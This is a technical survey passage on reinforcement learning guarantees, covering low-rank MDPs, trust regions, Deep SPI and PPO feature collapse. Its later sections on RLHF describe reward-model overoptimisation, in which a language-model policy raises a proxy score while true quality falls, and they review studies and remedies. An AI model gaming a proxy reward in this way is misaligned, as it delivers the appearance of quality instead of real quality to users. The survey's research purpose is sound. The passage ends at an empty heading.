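All of these guarantees for learned features assume realizability, meaning that the learner's class of candidates contains the true ones. For REP-LCB and REP-UCB, the class must contain both true factors, and every candidate must be a proper probability distribution over next states. If observations are camera images, some candidate must give the exact probability density of the next image. Uehara and Sun note that realizability is usually a stronger assumption for models than for value functions. If no candidate is exact, the training error stops shrinking before it reaches zero, and the one-step-back inequality multiplies the remaining error by $\omega\,d\,C^*_\pi$ under the square root.

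These results are consistent with the lower bound by Foster and colleagues because they give the learner a class of models. The environments in the lower bound also have low rank, but the learner there receives only two candidate value functions. A class of models for the same problem needs one model for each possible hidden group of states. The logarithm of the number of models therefore grows in proportion to the number of states, and so does the amount of data that the theorem requires.

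Users can check only some of the assumptions. They can compute $\omega$ if the system logged its action probabilities, and they can compare candidate models by their likelihood on held-out data. They cannot compute the relative condition number, because its definition uses the true features, which are unknown.

Low rank alone does not make learning feasible. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank MDPs and Rich Observations* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that has a class of policies but no candidate features, and that tries to do as well as the best policy in the class. A low rank still helps somewhat, because each of a policy's expected rewards is then a fixed linear combination of the previous $d$. Under the cart's expert, for instance, the rewards are 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on, and from the third step each equals the one before. The learner can therefore estimate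 the first $3d$ rewards by importance sampling from random behaviour and use their pattern to extrapolate the rest.

This replaces a data requirement exponential in the horizon with one exponential in the rank, roughly $(H/d)^{4d}|\mathcal A|^{3d}/\varepsilon^2$. Dann and colleagues prove that the exponential dependence on the rank is unavoidable. Even with two actions, some problems require on the order of

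$$\left(\frac{H}{d}\right)^{d/2}\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. With 200 steps and rank 20, that is $10^{10}/\varepsilon^2$. The polynomial bounds for REP-UCB and its successors therefore depend on the candidate class as much as on the environment.

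## Guarantees for small policy changes

The guarantees for low-rank environments allow a large change of policy, but they require data that cover the new policy and a candidate class that contains the true features. Another approach is to keep each policy change small. If the new policy behaves almost like the old one, it visits almost the same states, so the old data are still a fair sample of those states. The learner then collects new data and makes another small change.

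### The performance difference lemma

An exact formula gives the gain or loss from a change of policy. Let $\pi$ be the old policy, $\pi'$ the new one, and $A^\pi(s,a)$ the advantage of an action under the old policy. Then

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi'}}\left[A^\pi(s,a)\right]$$

This result goes back to *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002). The notes *Performance Difference Lemma* derive it one step at a time. If the new policy chooses the first action and the old policy chooses all later ones, the value of the starting state changes by the average advantage of that first action. The rest of the difference between the two policies' values is $\gamma$ times their difference from the next state on, and the same argument applies there. Repeating it forever gives a discounted sum of advantages along the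 new policy's path.

In the cart example, suppose the old policy is the expert and the new policy always goes straight. At the junction, going straight has a Q-value of 8.1, compared with 9 for turning, so its advantage is −0.9. On the verge, the expert would turn back at once, which has a value of 9. Taking one more step on the grass first reduces this to 8.1, so the advantage is again −0.9. Dividing the average advantage of −0.9 by $1-\gamma = 0.1$ gives −9, the full difference between the two policies' returns.

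The average is over the new policy's states, which the learner has not seen yet, so practical methods average over the old policy's states instead. The expert spends 10% of its discounted time at the junction and 90% on the road, where going straight has an advantage of zero. The estimated loss is therefore 0.9, a tenth of the true loss.

The estimate is much better when the change is small. Suppose the new policy follows the expert, except that with probability $\alpha$ at each step it goes straight regardless:

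| $\alpha$ | Loss estimated from the expert's states | True loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0090 | 0.0091 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.099 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 8.1 |

Reducing $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 divides the loss by about 10 and the gap by about 100. In general, the error of the estimate shrinks with $\alpha^2$ because it is a product of two quantities that are each at most proportional to $\alpha$: the average advantage of the new policy's actions in any state, and the difference in how often the two policies visit each state. Therefore, if a small change in some direction has a positive estimated gain, a small enough step in that direction actually improves the policy.

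### Trust regions

Trust-region methods use this fact by maximising the estimated gain while keeping the new policy close to the old one. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), from 2015, puts an explicit limit on how far the action probabilities may move. PPO, from 2017, replaces the limit with a change to the objective. Let $q = \pi'(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$ be the ratio of the new probability of a recorded action to the old one. PPO maximises

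$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\left[\min\Big(q\,A^\pi(s,a),\;\; \mathrm{clip}(q,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A^\pi(s,a)\Big)\right]$$

where the clip function replaces values outside the range with the nearest end of it. With $c = 0.1$, an action that had a probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage gains nothing more once its probability reaches 0.55. From then on, that sample's gradient is zero.

Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond the range, but it doesn't keep the ratio inside it. Updates for other states can still change the probability, because all states share the network's weights.

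The argument for small steps also depends on knowing the advantages. A learner with an encoder estimates them from its features, and it may change the encoder in the same update as the policy. *Deep SPI*, by Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, extends the theory to this case. SPI stands for safe policy improvement, which means updating the policy with a limit on how much worse the new one can be. The paper starts from two ways an update can go wrong.

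### Confounding policy updates

In one example, a state $s_1$ leads to $s_2$ with probability $1-\epsilon$ and to $s_3$ with probability $\epsilon$. The encoder gives $s_2$ and $s_3$ the same features. This is reasonable under the current policy, which nearly always takes a first action that is worth the same in both. A second action pays +2 in $s_2$ and $-2/\epsilon$ in $s_3$. An agent that switches to the second action has to take it in both states, because it cannot tell them apart. Without discounting, its expected return is

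$$(1-\epsilon)\cdot 2 + \epsilon\cdot\left(-\frac{2}{\epsilon}\right) = -2\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent wins 2 in nine episodes out of ten and loses 20 in the tenth, for an average of −0.2. If it could distinguish the states, it could take the second action only in $s_2$.

The old data contain little evidence of this problem. Suppose the current policy takes the second action once in 1,000 visits. The values of $s_2$ and $s_3$ then differ by only $0.001 \times 22 = 0.022$, so separating them barely improves a representation's value predictions. In 1,000 episodes, the agent has about a 59% chance of seeing the +2 at least once, but only about a 10% chance of seeing the −20. If it sees only the +2, its data will favor switching to the second action.

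This differs from policy confounding, where the policy itself creates the misleading correlation. Here the environment determines how often $s_3$ occurs, and the change of policy only makes the difference between the two states matter. More data would therefore prevent the harmful switch to the second action, but it would not repair the features. With enough trials, the average reward for the second action in the merged state approaches −0.2, so the agent keeps choosing the first action. The agent avoids the loss but never learns that it could collect +2 in the common state.

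### World models that are wrong off the usual path

The other example uses a world model, a learned copy of the environment that predicts rewards and next features. An agent can use it to plan or to practise on imagined experience. In an environment with four regions, the usual actions lead from the first region through the second to the fourth, which gives a reward of 1 per step. Another action leads from the first region to the third, where every reward is negative. The old policy seldom takes that action, so the model had little training data from the third region. It wrongly predicts a reward of 20 in part of that region, and the best policy under the model therefore goes straight to that part.

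The average error on the data can be low despite such a mistake, just as it was low despite the useless features of the rare state in the earlier three-state example. Planning worsens the problem because it favours the highest predicted rewards, which are often overestimates. Delgrange et al. call this an out-of-trajectory world model. Pessimism penalises uncertain predictions, whereas their method limits how far the agent can move towards them in one update.

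### Model losses and the neighbourhood

The theory measures the quality of features by how well a world model built on them predicts. For data from the old policy, it uses a reward loss and a transition loss:

$$L_R = \mathbb E\left|R(s,a) - \bar R(\phi(s),a)\right|, \qquad L_P = \mathbb E\left[\mathcal W\big(\phi(s'),\,\bar P(\cdot\mid\phi(s),a)\big)\right]$$

Here $\bar R$ and $\bar P$ are the model's rewards and transitions. The transition loss $L_P$ compares the true distribution of the next state's features with the predicted one, and $\mathcal W$ is the average distance probability mass must move to turn one into the other, as in bisimulation. If both the environment and the model are deterministic, $L_P$ is the average distance between the predicted and actual next features.

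The new policy must stay in a neighbourhood of the old one, in which every action's probability ratio satisfies

$$1-c \;\le\; \frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)} \;\le\; 1+c \qquad \text{in every state}$$

and no action goes from impossible to possible or the reverse. The limits look like PPO's, but they are binding, and they apply to all states and actions. For the cart's expert, who never goes straight at the junction, no policy in the neighbourhood ever does so.

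### What the theorems guarantee

*Approximate Planning* distinguishes three versions of the performance difference lemma, which compare two policies in one environment, one policy in two environments, or different policies in different environments. A learner with a world model needs the second version to bound the gap between the new policy's return in the model and its return in reality. This is difficult because the learner measured its losses under the old policy.

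Theorem 2 of *Deep SPI* bounds this gap. Let $\bar J$ be the return in the model, $D$ the largest probability ratio between the new policy and the old, and $T$ the old policy's average episode length. If $D$ is below $1/\gamma$, then

$$\left|J(\pi') - \bar J(\pi')\right| \;\le\; T\,\frac{L_R/\gamma + K_V L_P}{1/D - \gamma}, \qquad K_V = \frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K_P}$$

The Lipschitz constants $K_R$ and $K_P$ limit how fast the model's rewards and transitions can change between nearby feature vectors when the new policy chooses the actions. $K_V$ does the same for values. The theorem assumes that every episode eventually ends, that $\gamma$ is above 1/2, and that $K_P$ is below $1/\gamma$.

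The proof follows an error one step forward. Let $\Delta$ be the average gap between a state's true value under the new policy and its value in the model, over the states that the old policy visits. The gap in one state consists of an error in the reward, an error in the next features, and $\gamma$ times the gap in the next state. All three are averages over the new policy's actions. Switching to the old policy's actions, for which there are data, multiplies each by at most $D$. Because the next states of the old policy are distributed like its states overall, the last term contains $\Delta$ again:

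$$\Delta \;\le\; D\,(L_R + \gamma K_V L_P) + \gamma D\,\Delta$$

If $\gamma D$ is below 1, solving this for $\Delta$ gives a bound of $\gamma$ times the fraction in the theorem. If $\gamma D$ is 1 or more, the inequality holds for any $\Delta$, so it gives no bound. The last step of the proof uses the bound on the average gap to bound the gap at the start of an episode. Each episode has one reset, so resets make up $1/T$ of all steps, and an average gap of $\Delta$ could mean a gap of $T\Delta$ at the start.

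Theorem 3 turns this into a statement about improvement. If the encoder stays fixed during the update,

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;\ge\; \bar J(\pi') - \bar J(\pi) - \zeta$$

$$\zeta = T\left(\frac{L_R}{\gamma} + K_V L_P\right)\left(\frac{1}{1/D-\gamma} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

An improvement the model predicts is therefore real if it is larger than $\zeta$. The penalty has two parts because the model can be wrong about both policies. This addresses the out-of-trajectory problem because large model errors in some region can mislead the agent only as far as one update allows.

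Theorem 4 concerns merged states. For any tolerance $\tau$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over states drawn from the old policy's visits,

$$\left|V^{\pi'}(s) - V^{\pi'}(t)\right| \;\le\; K_V\, \bar d\big(\phi(s),\phi(t)\big) + \tau, \qquad \delta = \frac{4\,(L_R + \gamma K_V L_P)}{\tau\,(1/D - \gamma)}$$

where $\bar d$ is the distance between feature vectors. Two states with the same features then have nearly the same value under the new policy, not just under the old one. An earlier bound by Gelada and colleagues, from 2019, covered only an unchanged policy and divided the error by each state's share of the visits, which is zero for any single state in a continuous environment.

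The guarantee holds only with a certain probability, so it may not cover rare states. The proof shows that at most a share $\delta/2$ of visits go to states whose values the model gets wrong by more than $\tau/2$. A state like $s_3$ can be one of these states unless $\delta/2$ is smaller than its share of visits. If that share is 1%, $\gamma = 0.99$, $D = 1.005$ and $\tau = 1$, the combined loss $L_R + \gamma K_V L_P$ must be below 0.000025 to rule this out.

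### The guarantee in numbers

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the ratio has to stay below $1/0.99$, or about 1.0101. An action with a probability of 0.5 may rise to 0.505 in one update. The bound is already very loose near that limit:

| Largest ratio $D$ | Factor $1/(1/D-\gamma)$ |
|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 100 |
| 1.005 | 199 |
| 1.01 | 10,100 |
| 1.1 | No bound |
| 1.2 | No bound |

*The discount factor is 0.99 throughout.*

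The last two rows are the usual upper limits on the ratio in PPO, which clips it at 1.1 in Atari games and 1.2 in simulated robotics. To allow a ratio of 1.1, $\gamma$ would have to be below 0.91, so the agent would look only about 11 steps ahead. A ratio of 1.2 would require $\gamma$ below 0.83, or about 6 steps.

The accuracy required of the model also depends on episode length and smoothness. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps, $D = 1.005$ and $K_R = K_P = 1$, which makes $K_V = 100$. With rewards between 0 and 1, returns are at most 100. To guarantee an error of at most 10 in the predicted return, $L_R/\gamma + 100\,L_P$ must be at most 0.00005, so the transition loss must be below 0.0000005. Even with perfect transitions, a reward loss of 0.001, which would be excellent in practice, gives an error bound of about 200.

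The Lipschitz constants are hard to control. $K_V$ is 100 when $K_P$ is 1 and about 9 when $K_P$ is 0.9, and it grows without limit as $K_P$ approaches 1.0101. A designer can build networks whose outputs change slowly with the features, but $K_R$ and $K_P$ also depend on the policy. If the policy acts very differently at two nearby feature vectors, the rewards and transitions that follow can differ a lot. For discrete features, the constants are known in advance, with $K_P = 1$ and $K_R$ equal to twice the largest reward, which gives $K_V = 200$ here.

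The gain from an update must also exceed $\zeta$, but a small policy change can produce only a small gain. By the performance difference lemma, applied inside the model, a policy with $D = 1.005$ gains at most $0.005/(1-\gamma) = 0.5$ times the average size of the advantages. With 1,000-step episodes, $\zeta$ is 299,000 times the combined loss, so the theorem can guarantee an improvement only if the loss is below about two millionths of the average size of the advantages.

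A version of Theorem 3 for discrete features gives the amount of data an agent needs to estimate the losses. With the same settings, rewards of at most 1 and 95% confidence, estimating $\zeta$ to within 10 takes about $5\times10^{14}$ transitions from the old policy for a single update. Like the other theorems, this one is useful for showing which quantities control the error, not for certifying a trained agent.

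### From the theorems to an algorithm

The DeepSPI algorithm replaces the hard neighbourhood with PPO's clipping. Simply adding the model losses to PPO's objective would not respect the neighbourhood even approximately, because training the encoder on them changes the policy's action probabilities as a side effect. DeepSPI instead subtracts them from the advantage, so that clipping applies to them as well:

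$$U(s,a,s') = A^\pi(s,a) - \alpha_R\,\ell_R(s,a) - \alpha_P\,\ell_P(s,a,s')$$

Here $\ell_R$ and $\ell_P$ are the losses for a single transition, and $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_P$ are their weights. The encoder, model and policy all train on the current policy's data.

One test of the merging problem uses a small maze. From its starting position, the agent enters an upper corridor with probability 0.8 and a lower one with probability 0.2. Each corridor has five cells, and moving right gives a reward of 1 per cell. In the last cell, moving up instead gives a reward of about 5.3 in the upper corridor and about −47 in the lower one. The agent sees an image of the whole maze, so it could tell the corridors apart, but its encoder has only 256 possible outputs.

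| Behaviour in the last cell | Return from the start |
|---|---|
| Right in both corridors | 4.8 |
| Up in both corridors | −1.1 |
| Up in the upper corridor, right in the lower | 8.0 |

Over 10 random seeds, PPO reached a median of about 4.8 and DeepSPI about 8. PPO's encoder had merged the two final cells, while DeepSPI's kept them separate. PPO settled for the safe action, as an agent with merged features and enough data should, and did not make the disastrous switch to moving up.

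*Deep SPI* attributes the separation to Theorem 4. But under a policy that always moves right, the two final cells have the same value, so the theorem does not require different features for them. The reward loss is a more direct explanation. No single prediction for moving up can be close to both 5.3 and −47, so the encoder can reduce the loss by separating the cells, provided the agent still sometimes tries moving up. Training features to predict the outcome of each action has the same effect in the two-room example.

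In the maze experiment, DeepSPI also differed from PPO in both its model losses and its limit on the ratio, which was $1/\gamma$, as the theory requires, while PPO kept its default clipping. The model losses are the more likely cause of the result, because smaller steps alone would give an encoder no reason to separate the cells. Testing a PPO agent with the same narrow range would have shown which difference was responsible.

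### Results on Atari games

The larger test compared DeepSPI with PPO and with DeepMDP, which adds the same model losses to PPO's objective without clipping them. Each algorithm ran with eight seeds on the 57 standard Atari games. The games were made more random by repeating the previous action 30% of the time and starting episodes after up to 60 idle frames.

DeepSPI had better aggregate scores than both PPO and DeepMDP, and it did better than PPO in 41 of the full suite's 61 games. Its transition loss was lower than DeepMDP's by 0.14 on average (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), but their reward losses did not differ significantly. A DeepSPI run took about 62 minutes, compared with 17 for PPO and 60 for DeepMDP. The loss weights were tuned for DeepSPI and reused for DeepMDP, which may have put DeepMDP at a disadvantage.

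These runs used $\gamma = 0.99$ and clipped at 1.1, well above the limit of 1.0101, so the theorems do not cover them. The paper nevertheless describes the results as preserving the properties of safe policy improvement. The runs are evidence that clipping the model losses is a useful training method. The paper reports scores and model losses for these games but not how large the probability ratios became.

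A variant called DreamSPI trained the policy entirely on imagined experience from the world model, which is closer to the situation in Theorem 3. It learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score was lower than the other methods'. The researchers attributed this to the amount of data a world model needs when it can learn only from the current policy's experience.

### What many small steps add up to

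Each theorem compares a policy with its immediate predecessor. Nothing limits the total change, and an agent that could never move far from its first policy would not learn much. In the merging example, suppose the agent starts with a 0.001 probability of the second action and raises it as fast as the limit allows:

| Largest ratio per update | Updates to go from 0.001 to 0.5 | Largest possible ratio after 100 updates |
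|---|---|---|
| 1.0101 | About 620 | 2.7 |
| 1.1 | 66 | 14,000 |
| 1.2 | 35 | 83 million |

*The last column ignores the fact that no probability can exceed 1.*

Small steps help because the agent collects new data between them. As it takes the second action more often, it also receives the −20 more often, and the rising reward loss increasingly pushes the encoder to separate the two states. With a ratio of 1.0101, the agent has hundreds of updates in which to discover the problem before it greatly reduces the agent's return. An offline learner collects no new data. It can use the theorem for one step of about 1% away from the behaviour policy, but a second step would require data from the policy it has just computed.

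*Deep SPI* also proves that, in a finite environment, an agent that repeatedly picks the policy with the highest estimated gain in the neighbourhood never gets worse, and its values converge to the optimal ones. The result holds for any fixed $c$ between 0 and 1 but requires exact advantages, an initial policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, and samples from every state. With a learned model, each update can lose up to its own $\zeta$, and these losses add up. If $\zeta$ is 0.1 for every update, a hundred updates could together lose 10 more than the model predicts.

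The losses also cover only the states that the current policy visits. When the agent stops visiting part of the environment, errors there no longer affect the losses, and the features for those states may deteriorate. PPO agents in the Frozen T-Maze forgot the signal through a series of clipped updates, each based on fresh data. A guarantee can therefore hold for every update even though the features would fail if the agent had to return to its earlier behaviour.

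### Feature collapse in PPO

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) found in *No Representation, No Trust* that PPO's clipping can fail when the features deteriorate. They trained PPO on Atari games and simulated robots with the usual networks and settings, and varied how many times the agent went over each batch of data before collecting the next. More passes mean more updates on data from the same old policy. They ran each configuration with five seeds.

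| | Atari | Simulated robots |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 6 games | 4 robots, each with 2 types of network |
| Length of training | 100 million frames | 5 million steps |
| Passes over each batch | 4, 6 or 8 | 10, 15 or 20 |
| Clipping width $c$ | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Feature rank fell | 5 of 6 games | 7 of 8 combinations |
| Performance collapsed | 3 of 6 games | 3 of 4 robots |

The feature rank is the number of dimensions needed to reproduce 99% of the variation in the network's last hidden layer. The inputs to this layer's neurons grew steadily during training in every environment, and the rank eventually fell in most environments. Extra passes sped up both trends, but in the game Phoenix the agent collapsed even with the standard four passes when training ran for 200 million frames.

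At the end of a typical collapse in an Atari game, all the neurons in the last hidden layer were inactive. Every state then had the same features, which is the most extreme form of aliasing. As a result, the network gave the same action probabilities in every state, close to choosing at random.

Clipping should have prevented such a drastic change. In healthy networks, Moalla and colleagues found no clear relation between the quality of the features and how far the ratios exceeded the clipping limits, but near a collapse the ratios far exceeded them. In Atari, this change occurred when the rank of the features fell to single digits in a layer of 512 neurons.

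A toy model shows why. Suppose only one neuron is still active, with an output of 1 in state $x$ and 3 in state $y$. The policy chooses between two actions, with a probability of 0.5 each in both states, and the first action has a positive advantage in both. The probability of the first action is

$$\pi(a_1\mid s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\,\phi(s)}}$$

where $w$ is a single weight, initially zero. PPO raises $w$ until the probability in $x$ reaches its limit of 0.55, which happens at $w = 0.2$. At that point, the probability in $y$ is 0.65, a ratio of 1.29 instead of 1.1. The samples from $y$ stopped contributing when their own ratio reached the limit, but the samples from $x$ kept pushing the same weight.

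Clipping each sample works only if an update for one state has little effect on the others. This is roughly true on average when features are varied. As the features of different states become more alike, their updates increasingly change the policy in the same direction, and clipping a state's samples no longer prevents large policy changes in that state. These changes can then damage the features further. After a collapse, the agent cannot recover, because the network has also lost much of its ability to fit new targets.

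This matters for DeepSPI because its theorems assume that the ratio stays within the limits in every state. Its algorithm relies on the same clipping to keep it there, and clipping is least effective when the features are worst. The model losses may prevent a collapse, since a network that gives all states the same features predicts badly, but the Atari experiments did not measure feature rank.

### Remedies for feature collapse

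Moalla and colleagues tried to extend the trust region to the features themselves. Their method, Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), adds a penalty on how far the inputs to the last hidden layer move during an update:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\left[\lVert h_{\text{new}}(s) - h_{\text{old}}(s)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $h(s)$ is the vector of these inputs. The penalty applies to the inputs because an inactive neuron's output passes no gradient back. In Phoenix and another game, NameThisGame, they compared 15 runs with and without the penalty. With it, the rank stayed higher, fewer neurons died, the ratios exceeded the limits by less, and no run collapsed. They did not tune the strength of the penalty beyond choosing a power of ten that made it similar in size to PPO's objective.

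Other remedies had mixed results. Sharing all layers except the last between the policy and the value function helped in the same two games, where rewards are frequent. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, sharing made the features and the performance collapse. To test whether rare rewards were responsible, the researchers hid 90% of the rewards in Phoenix at random, and sharing became harmful there too. Resetting the optimiser's running averages after each batch, or making them decay faster, improved the features in Atari but did not reliably prevent collapse.

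PFO's success supports a link between features and trust regions, but it doesn't show which affects the other. The policy is computed from the features, so penalising changes to the features also makes each policy change smaller. PFO may work by keeping the features varied, by limiting policy changes, or both. The researchers claim a causal connection mainly around the collapse, not throughout training. Their networks were also small and had no normalisation layers, weight decay or memory, so larger modern networks may behave differently.

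## Reward models and base models in language model training

Researchers also use PPO to train language models. The language model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition appends that token to the text. The environment is fully known and never changes, but every update changes which texts the policy produces. Training depends on a reward model, which scores responses, and on a base model, the pretrained model where training starts. Both were trained on texts that the updated policy may no longer produce.

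### A linear head fitted to old comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses from an early policy, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. It is usually a language model with a linear head in place of its output layer, so it scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as $\phi(x,y)^\top\theta$. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ is

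$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\left(\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\right)^\top\theta\right)}$$

This formula uses only the difference between the features of the two compared responses. If the features of the early policy's responses hardly vary in some direction, the comparisons provide little information about the weight in that direction.

Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, so that the true value of an answer of $l$ hundred words is $4l - l^2$. The early policy writes between 50 and 150 words. The best linear fit over that range has a slope of 2, and a reward model with this slope ranks any two lengths in the range correctly, so testing its rankings on the early policy's answers would reveal no error. But the model also predicts that going from 100 words to 1,000 raises the value by 18, when it actually lowers the value by 63.

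A policy trained on this score would write ever longer answers. Overoptimisation means that the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by replacing human raters with a large "gold" reward model. This model labelled the comparisons for smaller proxy models and then judged the policies trained on them. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, in nats. The gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

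$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the reward model's size and data. The reward peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and is back to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, so removing the separate reward model does not remove the problem.

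### Accuracy as the policy moves

More comparisons of old responses may not help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when a reward model cannot express human preferences exactly, its best weights depend on the policy. In the length example, the best slope is 2 for answers of around 100 words and −2 for answers of around 300. Even unlimited data from a policy that writes the shorter answers would give the slope the wrong sign for a policy that writes the longer ones.

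They illustrated this with a toy problem in which an action is a point in the plane and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. As the policy moved, the reward model ranked fewer pairs of the policy's own actions correctly, and the true reward rose and then fell.

Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, weighted by how much more likely the current policy $\pi$ is than the first policy $\pi_1$ to produce both responses:

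$$w = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)\,\pi_1(y'\mid x)}$$

For whole texts, this weight is a product of per-token ratios, which makes importance sampling highly variable. If two responses have 100 tokens each and every token becomes 5% more likely, the weight for the pair is about 17,000. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest weight. They therefore flattened the weights in their language-model experiments by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014.

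The method did well nonetheless. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model and three random seeds, its summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for PPO. An 8-billion-parameter gold model was the judge. The method also changes the KL penalty, which normally keeps the policy close to the initial one, so that it refers to the policy from the previous stage instead. An ablation with one seed separates the two changes:

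| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value function reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the moving KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The moving reference alone accounts for about two thirds of the gain over PPO. Because the weights vary so little, the experiments are weak evidence that correcting the reward model's data distribution is what helps.

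A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark can differ from its accuracy on the policy's own responses, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports the two separately for each reward model it studies. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked the reward's error throughout training. It trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using a judge model's probability that an answer is correct as the reward. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. The policy's answers grew longer, but the reward did not rise with their length. Overoptimisation is therefore not inevitable, at least in a short run on questions with definite answers. A reward that tracked accuracy was not enough for fast learning, because in 57% of the groups of eight answers used for training, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, which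 left almost nothing to learn from.

### Collecting new comparisons

The direct remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model that judged the comparisons in place of people. In each round, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, retrained the reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They used eight random seeds for most configurations.

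After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at such distances if each round restarted the policy from the initial model, even when the reward model trained only on the latest comparisons. That version used no more data than the first round, so the improvement must come from which policy produced the responses. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats, but quadrupled the data. Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained under every design.

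Restarting the policy each round also mattered. When each round continued from the previous policy, a policy that had overoptimised early did not recover even with a better reward model, and its mean gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds.

Another approach changes the reward model's features instead of its labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model during PPO so that its features are similar for the old comparisons and the current policy's responses. It reports faster training and a higher true reward on a separate test set. The method resembles representation balancing in off-policy evaluation and has the same risk of merging cases that differ. Wolf and colleagues also list regularising the reward model's hidden states as a proposed remedy, but they did not test it.

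### How much improvement the comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move for a given number of comparisons. Their theorem concerns a simplified model in which the reward of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a random share $p$ of these responses admissible. With $M$ comparisons and a policy at most $K$ nats from the base policy, the gain in true reward is at most

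$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The two limits have separate proofs. For any $t > 0$, a shift of $K$ nats can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, and minimizing this bound over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The other limit holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are admissible. The comparisons give no information about other responses, so in expectation the policy can do no better than the best of those $2pM$.

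With $p = 1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the second limit only from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$. At 300,000 comparisons, moving more than about 13 nats from the base policy cannot raise this limit.

In this model, a comparison gives no information about responses outside the dataset, whereas a real reward model is useful because its features generalise. With real models, the peak gold reward still grew slowly with $M$. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. The first two fits are practically indistinguishable, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better for the larger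 proxies when the labels had no noise. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so they do not show what happens when training changes the policy.

### Best-of-N and the base model's coverage

A perfect reward is of little use if the model never produces a good response. The coverage coefficient measures this by comparing the desired policy $\pi^*$ with the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

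$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

If we treat a whole response as one action, this is the concentrability coefficient of a one-step problem.

Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. For example, two base models might answer problems that each have one correct answer, with a perfect checker choosing among their responses. The broad model answers each problem correctly with probability 0.1. The uneven model is always correct on 80% of the problems and is correct with probability 0.0001 on the rest.

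| | Broad model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss on the correct answers | 2.30 | 1.84 |
| Solved with 1 sample | 10% | 80% |
| Solved with 10 samples | 65% | 80% |
| Solved with 50 samples | 99.5% | 80.1% |
| Solved with 1,000 samples | 100% | 82% |

The uneven model has the lower loss and is far better with one sample, but the broad model is a better starting point for any method that can try 50 times. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, describe such differences with the coverage profile, which is the probability that a response from the desired distribution $\pi$ is at least $N$ times less likely under the model $\hat\pi$:

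$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

At $N = 50$, $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is 0 for the broad model and 0.2 for the uneven one. Chen and colleagues prove that when the number of samples is proportional to $N$, best-of-N's shortfall in reward relative to the desired policy is of the same order as $\mathrm{Cov}_N$.

### Why pretraining loss is a poor guide to coverage

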